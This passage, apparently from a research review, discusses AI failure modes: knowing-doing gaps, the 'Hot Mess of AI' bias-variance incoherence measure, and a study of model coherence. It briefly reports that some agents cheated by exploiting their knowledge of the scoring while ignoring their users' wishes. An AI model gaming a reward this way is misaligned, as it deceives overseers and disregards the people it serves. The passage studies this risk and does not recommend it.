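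Both readings can be right about the same model, since a gap that disrupts a harmful plan can also stop the model from following a safety rule it can recite. The reassuring reading is weaker for plans that allow retries, as many do, because a calculation about ten perfect steps leaves retries out. It also requires the gap to be about as large for harmful goals as for useful ones. Some of the agents that cheated used what they knew about the scoring but disregarded what they knew about their users' wishes, so their gap affected restraint more than ability.

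Developers have commercial reasons to close the gap, and they may be able to do so by adding a planner that acts on the model's predictions, without teaching the model anything new. By Richens and Everitt's converse result, the same causal model can be used to pursue any goal that depends on the variables it describes. A model's current failure to use this knowledge is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

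### Consistent and inconsistent errors

It also matters whether an agent's failures are consistent, because an agent that repeatedly pursues the same wrong goal can build on its earlier steps, which is mostly impossible if it fails differently each time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent systems may tend to be less consistent, and gave people as an example, calling them "a hot mess". People also show that inconsistent agents can be very capable.

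Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times. They split the error into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from each other:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about safety. In all of them, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The pattern may reflect the questions as much as the models, since some questions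 may allow more plausible long arguments than short ones.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second result was very noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This resembles a knowing-doing gap.

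Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that badly chosen training goals could still produce consistent errors, so they see more reason to work on reward hacking.

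The measure is easy to misread. The table shows the squared-error version, one of three used, for a question whose right answer is A.

| Answers over many attempts | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 100% | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 60% | 40% |
| A 40%, B 30%, C 30% | 60% | 55% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 10% | 90% |

The model in the last row makes the same mistake every time it errs, but 90% of its error counts as incoherent. When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, the measure equals its accuracy on that question. A more capable model can therefore score as more incoherent because it is right more often. This can't explain the results for long and short attempts, where accuracy was similar, but it makes the results for model size hard to interpret.

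In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. They also argue that a model's answers can vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to rule out both causes, asked each one 20 times, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Models trained on narrow material, such as insecure code, usually contradicted themselves much more.

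These were answers to questions, so a model could take the same position all 20 times and still act against it. Graham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman that found a model's stated preferences don't predict its behavior on real tasks.

The consistency of an error isn't enough to identify its cause either. A model that always passes over the untried buttons shows bias, but it may do so only out of habit, not because it lacks knowledge. Missing knowledge can produce bias if the model believes something false, or variance if it guesses.
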